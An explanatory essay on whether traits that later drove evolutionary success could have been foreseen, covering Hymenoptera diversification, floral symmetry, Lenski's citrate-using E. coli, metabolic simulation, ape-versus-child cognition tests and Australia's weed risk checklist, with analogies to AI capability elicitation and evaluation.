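Blaimer, Santos and colleagues (2023) tested several celebrated traits at once in *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*. Hymenoptera is the insect order that contains wasps, ants, bees and sawflies. Its earliest members ate plants. Later lineages became parasitoids, whose young each develop by eating a single host, usually another insect. Some parasitoids evolved a narrow waist, which lets a wasp bend its abdomen and aim its egg-laying tube. In one branch, that tube became a stinger. Several lineages later returned to feeding on plants, including bees, which collect pollen, and gall wasps, whose young grow inside swollen plant tissue.

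Blaimer and colleagues built a dated tree of 765 species from 94 families, using about 1,100 regions of DNA. For each trait they compared 30 models, including ones with hidden factors. They also ran two programs that detect changes in diversification without using trait data.

| Trait | Estimated origin | Did it go with faster diversification? |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitoid life | Once, about 234 million years ago | Unclear; the rate may have fallen at first |
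| Wasp waist | Once, about 226 million years ago | Unclear; a hidden factor seems to drive most of the pattern |
| Stinger | Once, about 142 million years ago | No support; the best model ignores the trait |
| Return to plant-eating | Several times, from about 105 million years ago | Yes |

Of the four traits, only the return to plants clearly passed. Most bees, for example, diversified at a rate of about 0.154 per million years, against 0.055 for the rest of the tree. Plant-eating alone can't be the explanation, because the sawflies and their relatives, which never gave it up, have only 7,882 described species, while the wasp-waisted group has 144,809. Blaimer and colleagues suggest that bees and gall wasps inherited the habit of placing each egg on or in a supply of food from their parasitoid ancestors, and applied it to pollen and galls. If they are right, the trait that helped these insects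 diversify was an exapted behaviour.

That explanation is still a hypothesis, and it has exceptions. Pollen wasps and one family of bees also returned to plants but have remained poor in species, while ants became very numerous without any detectable acceleration in diversification. Some biologists doubt that anyone can reconstruct diversification rates from dated trees of this kind at all. The three traits that didn't pass arose only once each, so the test had little chance of producing a firm result for them, and "unclear" in the table does not mean they were unimportant.

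### Why success can come late

A macroevolutionary lag is the delay between the origin of a trait or lineage and its diversification or dominance. In *Approaches to Macroevolution*, Jablonski (2017) attributes these lags to artefacts, changes within the lineage and events outside it.

A lineage that diversifies at a constant rate can seem to take off after a long delay. Suppose it diversifies at 0.086 per million years, the background rate that Alfaro and colleagues estimated for labrids. On average, the number of species grows as $N(t) = e^{0.086t}$, which doubles about every 8 million years. One species becomes about 13 after 30 million years and about 170 after 60, so most of the increase comes late even though the rate never changed. Gaps in the fossil record can also produce a false lag by hiding early members of a group. The labrid delay is harder to dismiss as an effect of steady growth,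 because the rate itself roughly doubled.

A real lag can also occur because a lineage still lacks something it needs to diversify. Blaimer and colleagues point out that insect diversity expanded rapidly only after some insects evolved wings that flex back over the body, though biologists have traditionally called winged flight the key innovation of insects. Jablonski thinks many supposed key innovations are the most visible in a series of innovations that built on one another. One sign of such a series is a sister group that shares many of the successful group's traits but stayed small.

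In other cases a lineage already has the traits it needs but succeeds only after its environment changes. A mass extinction may remove its competitors, or a change of climate may enlarge its habitat, as Jablonski suggests for the Antarctic fishes with antifreeze in their blood. A lack of hosts may have held back parasitoid wasps, which appeared about 230 million years ago. Many of the insect groups they now attack seem to have diversified mostly in the last 150 million years.

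In 2015, the botanists Michael Donoghue and Michael Sanderson proposed names for these two kinds of dependence. As Nürk, Linder and colleagues (2020) explain in *Diversification in evolutionary arenas*, a "synnovation" is a set of new traits that interact, such as wings and the ability to fold them. A "confluence" is a sequence of traits and outside events that come together along a lineage, such as parasitoid habits followed by a supply of hosts. Nürk and colleagues argue that the arrival of the missing element generally sets off a burst of new species. That element may be a trait that suits an existing environment, or an environment that suits a trait the lineage already had. In the second case, the trait may be an exaptation.

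The difference matters for forecasting. The parts of a synnovation are all in the organism, so an observer who thought to test them together could in principle see what they do. With a confluence, even a perfect examination of the organism would show no great advantage, because the advantage doesn't exist until the surroundings change.

### Three traits of a flower

The most thorough search for a combination of traits comes from flowering plants. In *Non-equilibrium dynamics and floral trait interactions shape extant angiosperm diversity*, O'Meara, Smith and colleagues (2016) scored six features of the flower, each with two possible states, in a random sample of 464 species from 134 families. Of the $2^6 = 64$ possible combinations, 31 did not occur in any sampled species.

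A model with separate rates for each of the 64 combinations of features would have 512 parameters, far too many to estimate from 464 species. The researchers instead split the combinations into two sets, such as flowers with petals and flowers without, and tested whether the sets diversified at different rates. They repeated this for every feature and every combination of features that the sample allowed, with 30 models each time and 19,657 in total. Ten of these models together received more than 99% of the statistical weight.

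In the best model, the fast set consists of flowers that have petals, are bilaterally symmetrical (with matching left and right halves, like an orchid) and have few stamens, the organs that carry pollen. These lineages diversified at a rate of 0.064 per million years, and all others at 0.038. O'Meara and colleagues call this roughly a doubling, though the ratio is closer to 1.7. A plausible mechanism is that a bilateral flower makes an insect approach from one direction, so a few well-placed stamens leave pollen on a precise part of its body. This would make plants that put pollen on different parts of the insect less likely to fertilise one another, so they could more easily become separate species.

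O'Meara and colleagues conclude that the three traits act together as a key innovation and that the benefit of symmetry depends on the other two. Their table of models supports this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. Models with all three traits have about 29% of the weight, models with symmetry alone have about 48%, and the rest pair symmetry with one of the other traits. Symmetry appears in all ten of the best models, so it very likely matters if any of these traits do. These figures give roughly even odds that its effect depends on at least one of the other two traits.

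The study also shows that a combination of traits can take a long time to evolve. In simulations using the estimated rates, a median of 11 million years passed before any lineage departed from the ancestral type of flower, and 71.5 million before one had all three traits. The fossil record is similar. Flowers with few stamens appeared within 20 million years of the first flowering plants, and bilateral flowers about 44 million years after that. At the estimated rates, 90% of species should eventually have all three traits, but only 38% of the sample did. Anyone judging the traits by how common they were would have underrated them for tens of millions of years.

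These models belong to the same family as BiSSE and share its weaknesses, as O'Meara and colleagues acknowledge. The combination arose many times, which partly protects against the problem of single origins. But the simulations fit the real plants only loosely: on average, just 7% of simulated species had the combination by the present day. Nine years later, Graciano, Burin and colleagues still described the true effect of floral symmetry on diversification as an open topic in *Interaction between floral rewards and floral symmetry shapes diversification dynamics* (2025).

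### When an advantage becomes a liability

Lake Victoria in East Africa once had a great variety of cichlids, which have the modified throat jaws, and many of them ate other fish. In the 1950s people introduced the Nile perch, a large predator without such jaws, and many cichlid species soon disappeared. According to UC Davis' *Cichlid Extinction in Lake Victoria Due to Specialized Jaw*, the prevailing theory was that the perch had eaten them.

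McGee, Borstein and colleagues (2015) offer a different explanation in *A pharyngeal jaw evolutionary innovation facilitated extinction in Lake Victoria cichlids*. The fish-eating cichlids were the most likely to die out, which suggests that competition for food played a part. National Geographic reports that their mouths were about as large as the perch's, but their solid throat jaws opened only half as wide. A cichlid could take many hours to eat a fish, while a perch could swallow its prey and hunt again. The perch also ate cichlids, so competition may not fully explain the extinctions.

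McGee and colleagues found a similar disadvantage across lineages of marine fishes, where the modified jaws made it harder to live as a predator on large, energy-rich prey. They argue that the same handicap shaped which cichlids evolved in Lake Tanganyika. The jaws had not changed in Lake Victoria. They were good enough for eating fish as long as every other fish-eater in the lake swallowed prey just as slowly, so nobody could have measured the handicap by comparing the cichlids with one another.

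### What would a list have caught?

A naturalist listing promising traits early in the history of these lineages would probably have included the crushing jaws and the stinger, because their uses are easy to see. She would have been right that they opened new ways of life, but she would have done much worse at predicting which lineages would multiply. Blaimer and colleagues chose their four traits already knowing how successful wasps, ants and bees had become, yet found clear support for only one, eating plants. The naturalist would have been most likely to leave that trait out, because the earliest members of the order already ate plants.

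Her list would also have included traits that never led to many species. Jablonski mentions the strikingly modified bodies of flamingos and anteaters, and notes that other groups diversified without any recognisable new trait.

Including combinations would have made the list much longer, since six floral features with two states each give 12 single entries but 60 pairs and 160 sets of three. The short list would have worked fairly well in this case because it would have included bilateral symmetry. But it would not have helped her anticipate the arrival of a perch or a new supply of hosts, because those weren't traits of the organisms she was examining.

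Biologists identified all of these traits in retrospect. They start from groups alive today and work backwards, so lineages that had a promising trait and died out are mostly missing from the comparison. Published results may also favour successes. *A global perspective on adaptive radiation* (Stroud, Day and colleagues, 2025) raises this suspicion about research on mobile pieces of DNA, one proposed driver of diversification. Evolution experiments that begin from a known point avoid some of these problems.

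The number of species is also a poor measure of competitive advantage. It would rank the human lineage low, because humans are a single species. The Nile perch displaced the cichlids of Lake Victoria without splitting into new species.

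## Can experiments reveal a trait's later use in advance?

Experiments can reveal a trait's later use in advance, but mostly when the experimenter already suspects that use. The best-studied case is a laboratory population of bacteria that took 15 years to start living on a chemical that had been in its flask since the first day. Other researchers later got a weak form of the same ability from the same ancestor in nine weeks by keeping the cells short of food. Computer models can also predict which foods a cell could live on before anyone offers them, if the modeller includes those foods.

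### Fifteen years beside an unused food

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestral strain. Every day his lab moves a hundredth of each culture into a fresh flask, where the cells multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations ($\log_2 100$). Every 500 generations the lab freezes a sample that it can revive later.

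The liquid contains a small amount of glucose, the intended food, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the citrate to a 1950 recipe that used it to help penicillin kill unwanted cells. Later laboratories copied the recipe, although they rarely needed so much citrate.

*E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. The cells have a gene, *citT*, for a transporter that brings citrate in, but it is silent in oxygen. Around generation 31,000, some cells in one of the twelve populations began to use citrate weakly. By generation 33,000, some of their descendants used it well, and these came to dominate the population, which had grown several-fold. The other eleven populations still had not acquired the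 ability when Minnich and Hovde (2025) discussed the experiment in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*.

Chance alone could explain the delay if the necessary mutation was very rare but equally likely on any day. Alternatively, earlier mutations might have been needed first. In 2008, Zachary Blount, then a student of Lenski's, and his colleagues published a test of these explanations. They revived 270 clones, each grown from a single cell, from many points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Seventeen citrate-using mutants arose from 13 of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that something in the later cells had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

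### Preparation, appearance and refinement

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) sequenced the genomes of 29 clones and divided the trait's history into three stages. During potentiation, accumulating mutations make the new ability possible. The ability first appears during actualisation and becomes effective during refinement.

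Actualisation came from a copying error that duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, putting a second copy of *citT* behind the on-switch of a neighbouring gene that is active in oxygen. The transporter did the same job under new conditions, and Blount and colleagues describe the change as an exaptation. When they put a single copy of this arrangement into a clone that was already potentiated, the cells did not begin to grow on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out. Although Lenski's flasks receive fresh glucose every 24 hours, the altered cells still had a competitive advantage of about 1%.

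Refinement began with extra copies of the new arrangement. Another important mutation switched on a second transporter. The first transporter pushes out succinate, a useful chemical, for each citrate it brings in, and the second recovers the succinate.

Potentiation is harder to study because it has no obvious outward sign. Blount and colleagues put many copies of the new arrangement into the ancestor and into clones from three branches of the population's family tree. All of them grew on citrate, but only the clone from the branch that had produced the original citrate users grew well. In the replays, 8 of 37 clones from that branch yielded citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two, counting only clones that the researchers could place on the tree.

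*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, 2015) identified one of the preparatory mutations. The mutation made the enzyme citrate synthase more active, which helped cells consume acetate, a waste product they release while eating glucose. It also helped keep the first weak citrate users from dying out. Once their descendants used citrate well, the same mutation became harmful, and further mutations brought the enzyme's activity below its original level.

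A biologist at generation 25,000 could have measured the benefit for acetate use but would have had no reason to connect it with citrate. Blount and colleagues knew of no visible trait that separated potentiated clones from the rest, so they had to rerun evolution and see which clones evolved citrate use.

The replays also showed that growth on citrate was easier to anticipate than the mutations that produced it. Blount and colleagues examined 19 of the new citrate users, and all had mutations affecting *citT*. Some had duplicated the gene, though no two duplications had the same boundaries. In others, a mobile piece of DNA had landed beside the gene and switched it on, and in one, a large piece of chromosome had flipped. A genetic test for the original duplication would have missed most of these mutants, while a test of growth on citrate would have detected them all.

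### The same ability in nine weeks

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) challenged the view that the long delay in Lenski's experiment meant the trait was extremely hard to evolve. They noticed that a biologist named Hall had obtained citrate-using *E. coli* in 14 days in 1982, six years before Lenski's experiment began. Hall had been trying to get the bacteria to eat a different chemical, but they grew on the citrate in his medium instead.

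Van Hofwegen and colleagues distinguish a screen, in which both the mutant and its parent can grow, from direct selection, in which only the mutant can. Lenski's flasks were an unintended screen for citrate use, because every cell could live on glucose. In the new experiments, the researchers gave the cells citrate as the only food, or added just enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations and then left the cells for a week before moving them. These experiments produced 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within 12 generations.

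In one set of 12 flasks, Lenski's own ancestral strain grew at his original concentration of citrate. Within nine weeks, or about 60 generations, six of the flasks contained citrate users. Five of those six had glycerol in place of glucose, so the evidence is weaker for Lenski's exact mixture of glucose and citrate. The mutants from this strain also had only the weak form of the ability. *E. coli* K-12, a different laboratory strain, produced citrate users in 15 of 16 flasks.

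Van Hofwegen and colleagues conclude that the rarity of the trait was an artefact of Lenski's conditions. Cells with extra copies of *citT* have a small advantage after the glucose runs out, but the extra DNA puts them at a disadvantage once fresh glucose arrives the next day. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, likewise suggest that intermittent selection may explain the delay better than dependence on particular earlier events.

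Leon and colleagues measured how the first step would have affected fitness at different times under Lenski's conditions. They inserted an active copy of *citT* into the ancestor and into strains from later generations, then made each altered strain compete against an otherwise identical one without it. In the ancestor, the insertion gave an advantage of about 1%, near the limit of what they could measure. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of those it cut competitive fitness by more than 20%. In the genetic background where the ability eventually appeared, the advantage was 2.4%.

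They infer that the first citrate users, if any arose early on, would have lost to cells with mutations that improved glucose use by much more. Between about generations 10,000 and 20,000, the lineage picked up changes that made the first step harmful. By generation 29,000 the step was useful again, and competing mutations had become less valuable because the cells were already well adapted to glucose. Someone who tracked the value of this step and extrapolated from the middle of the experiment, when it was negative, would have been falsely reassured.

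Leon and colleagues think starvation hides this history. If cells without the mutation can't multiply at all, the mutation is useful in any genetic background, whatever else the cells might gain from glucose.

Minnich and Hovde are not persuaded. They estimate the odds of switching on *citT* at about $10^{-5}$ and those of the mutation that recovers succinate at about $10^{-9}$, so the odds of both occurring in one cell are about $10^{-14}$. Lenski's populations had produced roughly $10^{14}$ cells by generation 33,000, enough to expect about one success by chance alone. They also note that the gene for recovering succinate is broken in Lenski's strain but works in K-12. They think all twelve populations would probably have acquired the trait quickly if Lenski had used K-12. This remains a prediction, because their own K-12 experiments starved the cells for much longer periods than Lenski's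 did.

The calculation leaves out the replays, in which clones from one branch of the family tree evolved citrate use about eight times as often as clones from the others. If only those two mutations mattered, the branch should have made no difference, so earlier history probably did matter in Lenski's flasks. For forecasting, though, it matters more that the ancestor was close to being able to use citrate, and that a few weeks of the right treatment could reveal this.

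The difference between Lenski's flasks and those in which the cells were starved closely parallels elicitation in AI. A model can do well at everyday tasks without using a dangerous ability, just as cells could live on glucose without using citrate. Eleven populations that went tens of thousands of generations without evolving citrate use would have looked like strong evidence that the strain could not acquire it. An evaluator who rewards a model for one specific task applies something like direct selection, as in the starved flasks.

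When an evaluator fine-tunes a model, it can be unclear whether the training drew out an existing ability or taught a new one. Van Hofwegen and colleagues tested the same question in bacteria by putting cells without *citT* through the same selection. None became able to use citrate, so the ability depended on a gene that the other cells already had. Their result also shows that elicitation can understate an ability, since nine weeks of selection brought out only the weak form in Lenski's strain. Direct selection, like fine-tuning, also requires someone to choose the target.

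### Simulating what a cell could eat

Growing every possible bacterium on every food would take far too long, so biologists also simulate metabolism. The usual method, flux balance analysis, starts with a list of the chemical reactions a cell can carry out. In *Evolutionary Plasticity and Innovations in Complex Metabolic Reaction Networks*, Matias Rodrigues and Wagner (2009) represent this list as a string of 5,870 digits, one for each known reaction, with a one if the reaction is present and a zero if it is absent.

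The program then builds a table $S$ with a row for each chemical and a column for each reaction. An entry shows how many molecules of that chemical the reaction makes or, if negative, uses up. If $v$ is the list of reaction rates, a cell in a steady state has to satisfy $Sv = 0$, which means nothing inside it piles up or runs out. The program finds the rates that produce the most new cell material while satisfying this equation and a limit on how fast food can enter. If the maximum is zero, it predicts that the cell can't grow.

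Suppose a cell takes in up to 10 units of food an hour and turns it into chemical A, a second reaction turns A into B, and growth uses A and B in equal amounts. The cell grows fastest when it converts half of its A into B, which gives a growth rate of 5. Without the second reaction, the cell has no B and cannot grow. Real models have hundreds or thousands of reactions, but their predictions of whether a cell will grow agree well with experiments on well-studied organisms.

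Matias Rodrigues and Wagner used the method to build 1,000 random metabolisms that could all sustain life on glucose. On average, two of them differed in about a third of their essential reactions. Testing whether a metabolism can sustain life on glucose therefore reveals rather little about which reactions it contains or what else it might do.

Hosseini, Barve and Wagner (2015), in *Exhaustive Analysis of a Genotype Space Comprising 10^15 Central Carbon Metabolisms*, examined a smaller system exhaustively. Each of 51 reactions at the core of *E. coli*'s metabolism can be present or absent, which gives $2^{51}$ combinations, or about two quadrillion. For every combination, they predicted whether a cell with those reactions could live on each of ten foods. Only about one in a million combinations would allow it to live on glucose.

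Wagner's group had already studied unselected abilities in random samples of larger metabolisms. In *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, Hosseini and Wagner (2016) used the complete map to measure how often metabolisms that can live on one food can also live on others. Of the metabolisms that could live on glucose, 95% could also live on at least one of the other nine foods. This share was lowest, at 38%, for metabolisms that could live on alpha-ketoglutarate. Those that could live on acetate could, on average, live on more than five other foods.

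Some of these extra abilities are unsurprising. For instance, every metabolism that could live on fructose could also live on glucose, a closely related sugar. Hosseini and Wagner also checked whether the extra abilities came from spare reactions. They examined minimal metabolisms, which can't lose any reaction without losing the ability to live on their original food. Of the 161 minimal metabolisms for glucose, 154 could still live on another food, but 146 of those could live on only one other. Of the 76 for acetate, 16 could live on another food. Metabolisms with more reactions generally had more extra foods.

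Unselected abilities are therefore normal in this system, and a computer can list them without anyone growing the cells. But the list covers ten foods, and the method doesn't predict whether a cell will switch on the genes it has. A model that counted the citrate transporter as available would probably have predicted that Lenski's ancestral strain could grow on citrate with oxygen present. That prediction would have been wrong for that strain, but it would have identified an ability it could evolve.

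### Do new abilities give warning?

AI developers rely on a weaker ability appearing before a dangerous one. Szappanos, Fritzemeier and colleagues (2016) tested a similar idea about metabolism in *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion*. They asked how evolution could produce an ability that needs two new reactions when neither is useful on its own in a given environment. They proposed that one of the two might be useful in another environment, where cells would acquire it first.

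Szappanos and colleagues simulated *E. coli* in 1,776 environments that differed in a single nutrient. In 321 of them, *E. coli* could grow only with reactions borrowed from other organisms. One new reaction was enough in 69 of these environments, and 118 needed two. The researchers found 538 pairs of reactions that, in at least one environment, allowed growth only when both were added. In 40% of the pairs, one of the reactions allowed growth on its own in some other environment. For example, living on the chemical chorismate takes two new reactions, and one of them alone lets the cell live on the amino acid phenylalanine.

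The 40% figure makes warnings look more common than they are, because many of the pairs lead to the same environment and share the same useful reaction, which can be counted many times. Of the 118 environments that need two reactions, cells could reach only about ten (8.5%) by steps that were each useful. For the other 108 or so, neither reaction allowed growth anywhere without the other. The 69 environments that need a single reaction have no intermediate stage. In the model, about 177 of these 187 new abilities would therefore appear without a useful intermediate step.

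An evaluator cares more about the outcome than about the number of routes to it, so the 8.5% figure is the better guide to how often a useful precursor exists. The precursor may still show up in an unexpected place. A biologist worried about chorismate would have to test growth on phenylalanine and know why it mattered.

This evidence doesn't establish how likely an AI model is to show a precursor. The simulation adds whole reactions and records only whether the cell can grow, so it can't show a weak ability improving. Real abilities often start weak. In Lenski's experiment, the earliest known bacterium able to use citrate comes from generation 31,500, about seven months of daily transfers before the population expanded. A precursor can also give warning before it is useful, because a chemist can look for an enzyme that doesn't yet benefit the cell, and an AI evaluator can test part of a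 skill.

The simulation also treats all possible routes alike, whereas evolution takes some more often than others. Szappanos and colleagues therefore reconstructed when the ancestors of 943 bacteria had gained the relevant genes. In 33 cases, the model identified one enzyme of a pair as a stepping stone, and bacteria had tended to gain that enzyme earlier in 65% of them, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is too unreliable to give advance warning. Where the model found no stepping stone, bacteria were more likely to have gained both genes at once, which they can do by picking up several genes together from other bacteria.

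### A prediction from enzymes' side activities

New abilities can also come from enzymes the cell already has, because many enzymes act weakly on chemicals other than their usual ones. Szappanos and colleagues used this weak activity to test their idea in the laboratory. Normal *E. coli* can't live on the related chemicals propylene glycol and ethylene glycol. In an old report, mutants able to use ethylene glycol had come from mutants that already used propylene glycol. The team predicted that bacteria adapted to propylene glycol would more easily evolve the ability to live on ethylene glycol.

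About 100 billion ordinary cells yielded no mutant that could grow on propylene glycol or ethylene glycol. In a strain with roughly 1,000 times the normal mutation rate, 1.5 cells in a billion could grow on propylene glycol, but none could grow on ethylene glycol. But among cells that had adapted to propylene glycol, about 3.8 in a billion could grow on ethylene glycol, an increase of at least a hundredfold.

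The team then tried to build the route deliberately. Earlier work had shown that cells need to keep the gene *fucO* switched on to grow on propylene glycol. Its enzyme normally helps break down the sugars fucose and rhamnose. Forcing cells to make more of this enzyme let them grow on propylene glycol, as expected. It also raised the rate of mutants that could grow on ethylene glycol to about 20 in a billion, even at the normal mutation rate. One of these mutants had about ten copies of a second gene, *aldA*. When the researchers increased the activity of both genes in ordinary cells, the cells grew on ethylene glycol, but increasing either alone was not enough. The *fucO* enzyme probably acts on ethylene glycol as a side reaction, and the *aldA* enzyme, which acts on many different chemicals, processes the product.

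Szappanos and colleagues had predicted the order of the two abilities and the role of *fucO*, but they learned about *aldA* only by reading the genome of a successful mutant. They also started from the old report, so the experiment confirms a good lead but doesn't show that they could have found ethylene glycol without that report.

### What made foresight possible

The predictions about metabolism worked because the chemistry is unusually well understood. Biologists know what many of a cell's reactions use and make, so they can work out what a new combination of reactions would do before any cell has it. AI developers can inspect every number in a model, but they have no comparable knowledge from which to calculate what tasks the model could perform.

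Foods are also much easier to list than the uses of a general-purpose tool. Szappanos and colleagues could list 1,776 environments because they knew which nutrients a cell might be able to import. The list may have been incomplete, but it included many foods that nobody had a special reason to suspect.

Researchers also needed to test many variants. The glycol experiment depended on finding a few cells in a billion, and Hosseini and colleagues had to consider quadrillions of metabolisms. AI evaluators can likewise test many copies of a model. But in Lenski's flasks, a large number of cells did not make up for the wrong conditions. The flasks had produced about $10^{14}$ cells by the time one population could use citrate well.

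Lenski's laboratory had a short list of candidate foods in 1988: the ingredients of its own growth medium. Testing each one as the main food would have led to citrate, but a test lasting a day or two would probably have confirmed the textbook view that *E. coli* can't use it, because the first mutants from Lenski's strain that could use citrate took weeks to appear even when Van Hofwegen and colleagues were looking for them.

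## Have tests on other species picked out the traits that mattered?

AI evaluators usually give each new model a fixed set of tests. Biologists have done much the same with animals and plants, and in two cases they can compare the scores with how the species fared. When apes and young children took the same set of tests, the children did much better on social skills, but the designers already knew how successful humans had become and chose the social tests with humans in mind. A checklist that Australia uses to screen imported plants has identified about 90% of major invaders in trials, but much of its information comes from places where the same plants have already caused trouble.

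### Toddlers and apes on the same tasks

Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the other great apes. If the extra tissue simply provides more general intelligence, humans should outdo apes by about the same margin at every kind of thinking. The psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues instead favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that children have special skills for learning from other people and acquire most of their other distinctive abilities that way. If so, at some early age children should be no better than apes at dealing with objects but already much better at dealing with other individuals.

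Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as copying a solution someone had demonstrated or working out what a person was trying to do.

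| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward that changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling which tools will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding cues such as pointing | 84% | 63% | 65% |
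| Pointing to obtain a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

An examiner who used only the physical tasks would have concluded that children and chimpanzees were equally able. Children did significantly better on four of the ten tasks and chimpanzees on three, with no significant difference on the other three. A reasonable test battery could therefore have missed the social dimension.

However, the exact tie is partly due to the study's design. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose children at an age when their physical skills are about the same as a chimpanzee's. Adults would have beaten the chimpanzees at many physical tasks too. Physical tests alone would thus have missed the human advantage early in development, when an evaluator looking for a precursor capability would want to find it.

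Herrmann and colleagues tested for the right trait because they had a theory about what makes humans different. They say that their focus on humans and culture strongly influenced their choice of social tasks, and that a different set of tests could have given different results. Someone examining the common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees six million years ago, without knowing what would follow, would have had less reason to test whether those animals copied one another.

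The scores also don't track success very well across other species. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have since tested ten more primate species and four kinds of parrot with all or part of the battery. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons scored largely like apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, as Herrmann and colleagues themselves point out, so a high social score alone doesn't identify a species that will build cities.

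### Did the apes get a fair test?

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that studies of this kind can't separate the effects of evolution from those of upbringing. They list five differences besides species between the apes and children in the 2007 study: test setting, earlier practice with similar tasks, recruitment, test procedures and age. The children were two years old, while the apes were between 3 and 21. The apes also took the tests in cages, and most had much less experience with people pointing at things than the children had.

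In an earlier study of pointing, children were better on average than apes at using a person's gesture to find a hidden object. But two of the apes, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika, had grown up in human surroundings. When Leavens compared only those two with the children, they did about as well as the children did.

Small differences in procedure can also create an apparent gap between species. In another study, infants sat less than two metres from a toy they couldn't reach, and about half pointed at it from where they were. The apes started six metres from their food, and none of the ten gestured before walking over to it. Leavens and colleagues later tested 166 chimpanzees with food placed at distances closer to those used with the infants, and about half signalled from where they were.

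Herrmann and colleagues had answered some objections in advance. Earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no significant difference in how apes performed with human and ape partners. The children were also shyer than the apes towards new people and objects, and boldness did not correlate with social scores in any of the species. These findings make it less likely that the apes did badly because they were uneasy with the experimenters. They don't address the children's two years of practice, which could plausibly account for the gap in understanding pointing. The gap in copying a solution, 86% against 10%, is much larger and harder to explain by practice, although children also practise copying every day.

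AI evaluators would call this a dispute about under-elicitation, because the battery may have tested the right ability without drawing out the apes' best performance. But both sides agree that growing up among people who teach and communicate greatly affects what an individual can do. If Leavens and colleagues are right, even more of the human advantage comes from outside the individual.

### Knowledge that belongs to a group

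In 1848 the surviving members of John Franklin's British Arctic expedition abandoned their ships near King William Island, in a region where Inuit had long made a living. None of the expedition's 129 men came home. There is no reason to think a sailor would have scored worse than an Inuit hunter on a test of memory or reasoning, but the hunter had learned from earlier generations how to catch seals through the ice and make clothing warm enough for the winter. The sailors could not have worked all of this out for themselves in a few seasons, though disease and the size of the party probably also contributed to the disaster.

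Many researchers think that this accumulation of knowledge, rather than any individual's cleverness, is the main human advantage. Other apes also pass on some habits, but people improve on what they inherit and pass on the improvements. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this process matters, and they expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills.

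A simple model shows why tests of individuals can miss the effect. Suppose each generation makes $a$ useful discoveries and keeps a fraction $f$ of what the previous generation knew. If $K_t$ is the knowledge of generation $t$, then

$$K_{t+1} = fK_t + a,$$

and the total eventually levels off at $a/(1-f)$. A group that keeps half of its knowledge ends up with $2a$, one that keeps 90% with $10a$, and one that keeps 99% with $100a$. All three groups are equally inventive. On a test of copying, the difference between 90% and 99% would look modest, yet it gives one group ten times as much knowledge as the other. Real groups are more complicated, because larger ones can make more discoveries and one discovery often leads to another, but both of these effects could widen the gap further.

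The battery did test the ability to copy a solution, which contributes to this advantage. It could not measure the advantage itself, which takes many people and many generations to appear. An AI evaluation that runs each copy of a model separately and erases its notes afterwards has the same limit if users will let the copies build on one another's work.

### A checklist for imported plants

People introduced most of Australia's weeds on purpose, for gardens, farms and other uses. Weber, Panetta and colleagues (2009), in *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*, explain that the government adopted its weed risk assessment system in 1997 to reduce the cost and damage of introducing serious weeds. The system replaced an earlier screening procedure. Assessors have to judge a plant before it arrives, much as a developer has to judge a model before releasing it.

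According to the Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system*, an assessor answers up to 49 questions about a plant's history and distribution, undesirable traits, and biology. The questions cover whether it has thorns, whether it is toxic to animals and how its seeds spread, among other things. A typical question adds a point for "yes", subtracts one for "no" and leaves the score unchanged if the answer is unknown. A plant that scores below 1 may be imported, and one that scores above 6 may not. A plant that scores in between stays out until someone evaluates it further.

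The system's developers set these thresholds by trying it on 370 species, from notorious weeds to useful crops. Researchers then tested it in other countries on plants whose local behaviour they could check. *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared results from New Zealand, Florida, the Czech Republic, the Bonin Islands of Japan, and two sets of tests covering Hawaii and other Pacific islands. On average, the system correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of plants that had not become invasive. According to *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system*, the tests differed in the proportion of weeds among the test species and in the evidence assessors needed before answering a question, but the system still performed well across very different climates.

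Ecologists generally regard a history of invasion elsewhere as the best single predictor of whether a species will become invasive. The Victorian Government's *Environmental weed risk screen*, a quicker test for plants already found in the state, is based only on how a species has behaved elsewhere and what it is doing in Victoria now.

A question about a plant's history has an advantage over one about its thorns or seeds, because the assessor needn't know why the plant succeeded. Even if the plant spread because of a trait missing from the checklist, such as an obscure feature of its roots, its record would still count against it.

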